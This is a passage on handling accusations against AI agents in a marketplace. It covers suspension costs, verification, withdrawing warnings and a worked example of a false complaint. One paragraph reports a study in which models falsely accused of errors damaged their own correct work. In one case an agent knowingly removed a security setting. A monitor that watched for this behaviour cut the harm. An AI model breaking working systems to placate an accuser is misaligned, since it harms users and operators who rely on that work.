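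The safety of suspension depends on the accuracy of the check that follows. Suppose suspension prevents all harm during the check and costs an honest D the same $50. If $100,000 is at stake and the verifier wrongly clears 10 per cent of dishonest agents, suspending D is cheaper than excluding it without a check only when p is below about 4 per cent. If the verifier wrongly clears only 1 per cent, that threshold rises to about 32 per cent. A marketplace that wants to avoid excluding honest agents should therefore spend more on verification when the possible harm is severe.

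### Answers and corrections

An accused agent may be bad at defending itself. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* tested 14 models with false accusations, and the worst damaged its own correct work in 60 per cent of runs. One agent recognised that removing a website's security certificate setting would cut off secure access, but removed it anyway. A safeguard that monitored agents for signs of this behaviour cut the harm by 74 per cent.

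A marketplace should therefore preserve the disputed files before it contacts D, tell D that nobody has verified the claim, and ask D for records instead of a repair. It should also notify D's operator. Johnson's rules include this step for serious penalties, partly because many agents don't remember earlier sessions and may not know they are under a penalty.

If a warning turns out to be false, the correction has to reach every agent that received the warning. The marketplace can keep a list of recipients, but some will have passed the warning on privately to agents that aren't on the list. Agents should therefore look up a warning's current status before each decision, and ignore any warning whose status they haven't confirmed within the past day. Chard and colleagues give similar advice about Cairn's scores, which can go out of date once an agent has stored them.

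Agents also have to undo what they concluded from a withdrawn report. If F lowers D's score because of C's report, it should store the report number with the change so that it can recalculate the score if C withdraws the report. Undoing the conclusion is harder if F has summarised the warning in its own notes, because the summary may remain after F deletes the report.

### One accusation from filing to withdrawal

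The following example combines these choices. None of the proposals tests them together.

1. On Monday, C reports that D deleted 1,200 valid customer records, and pays a $70 deposit. The marketplace confirms the signature, the payment and the fingerprints of the files, but not the claim.
2. It preserves the files and notifies D and its operator. Until the check is finished, D can't take data-cleaning jobs worth more than $50. Its translation work continues.
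3. A had planned to give D a $100 job. It sees the report, gives D half the job and gives the other half to E. B then forwards C's report to A, but A recognises the number and doesn't count it again.
4. On Tuesday, D's operator produces C's instructions, which told D to remove duplicates. C withdraws the report.
5. The verifier finishes the check anyway, since D could have pressured C into withdrawing a true complaint. It finds that every deleted record was an exact copy of one that D kept.
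6. On Wednesday, the marketplace lifts the limit and sends the correction to everyone who received the report. A and F recalculate D's score without it. One agent is offline and misses the message, but it has to look up the report before it can use it again.

The correction doesn't bring back the $50 of work that went to E. The marketplace can compensate D with $50 from C's deposit and use the other $20 to pay for the check. But if C loses $70 for an honest mistake, it may not report the next agent that really does delete its records.
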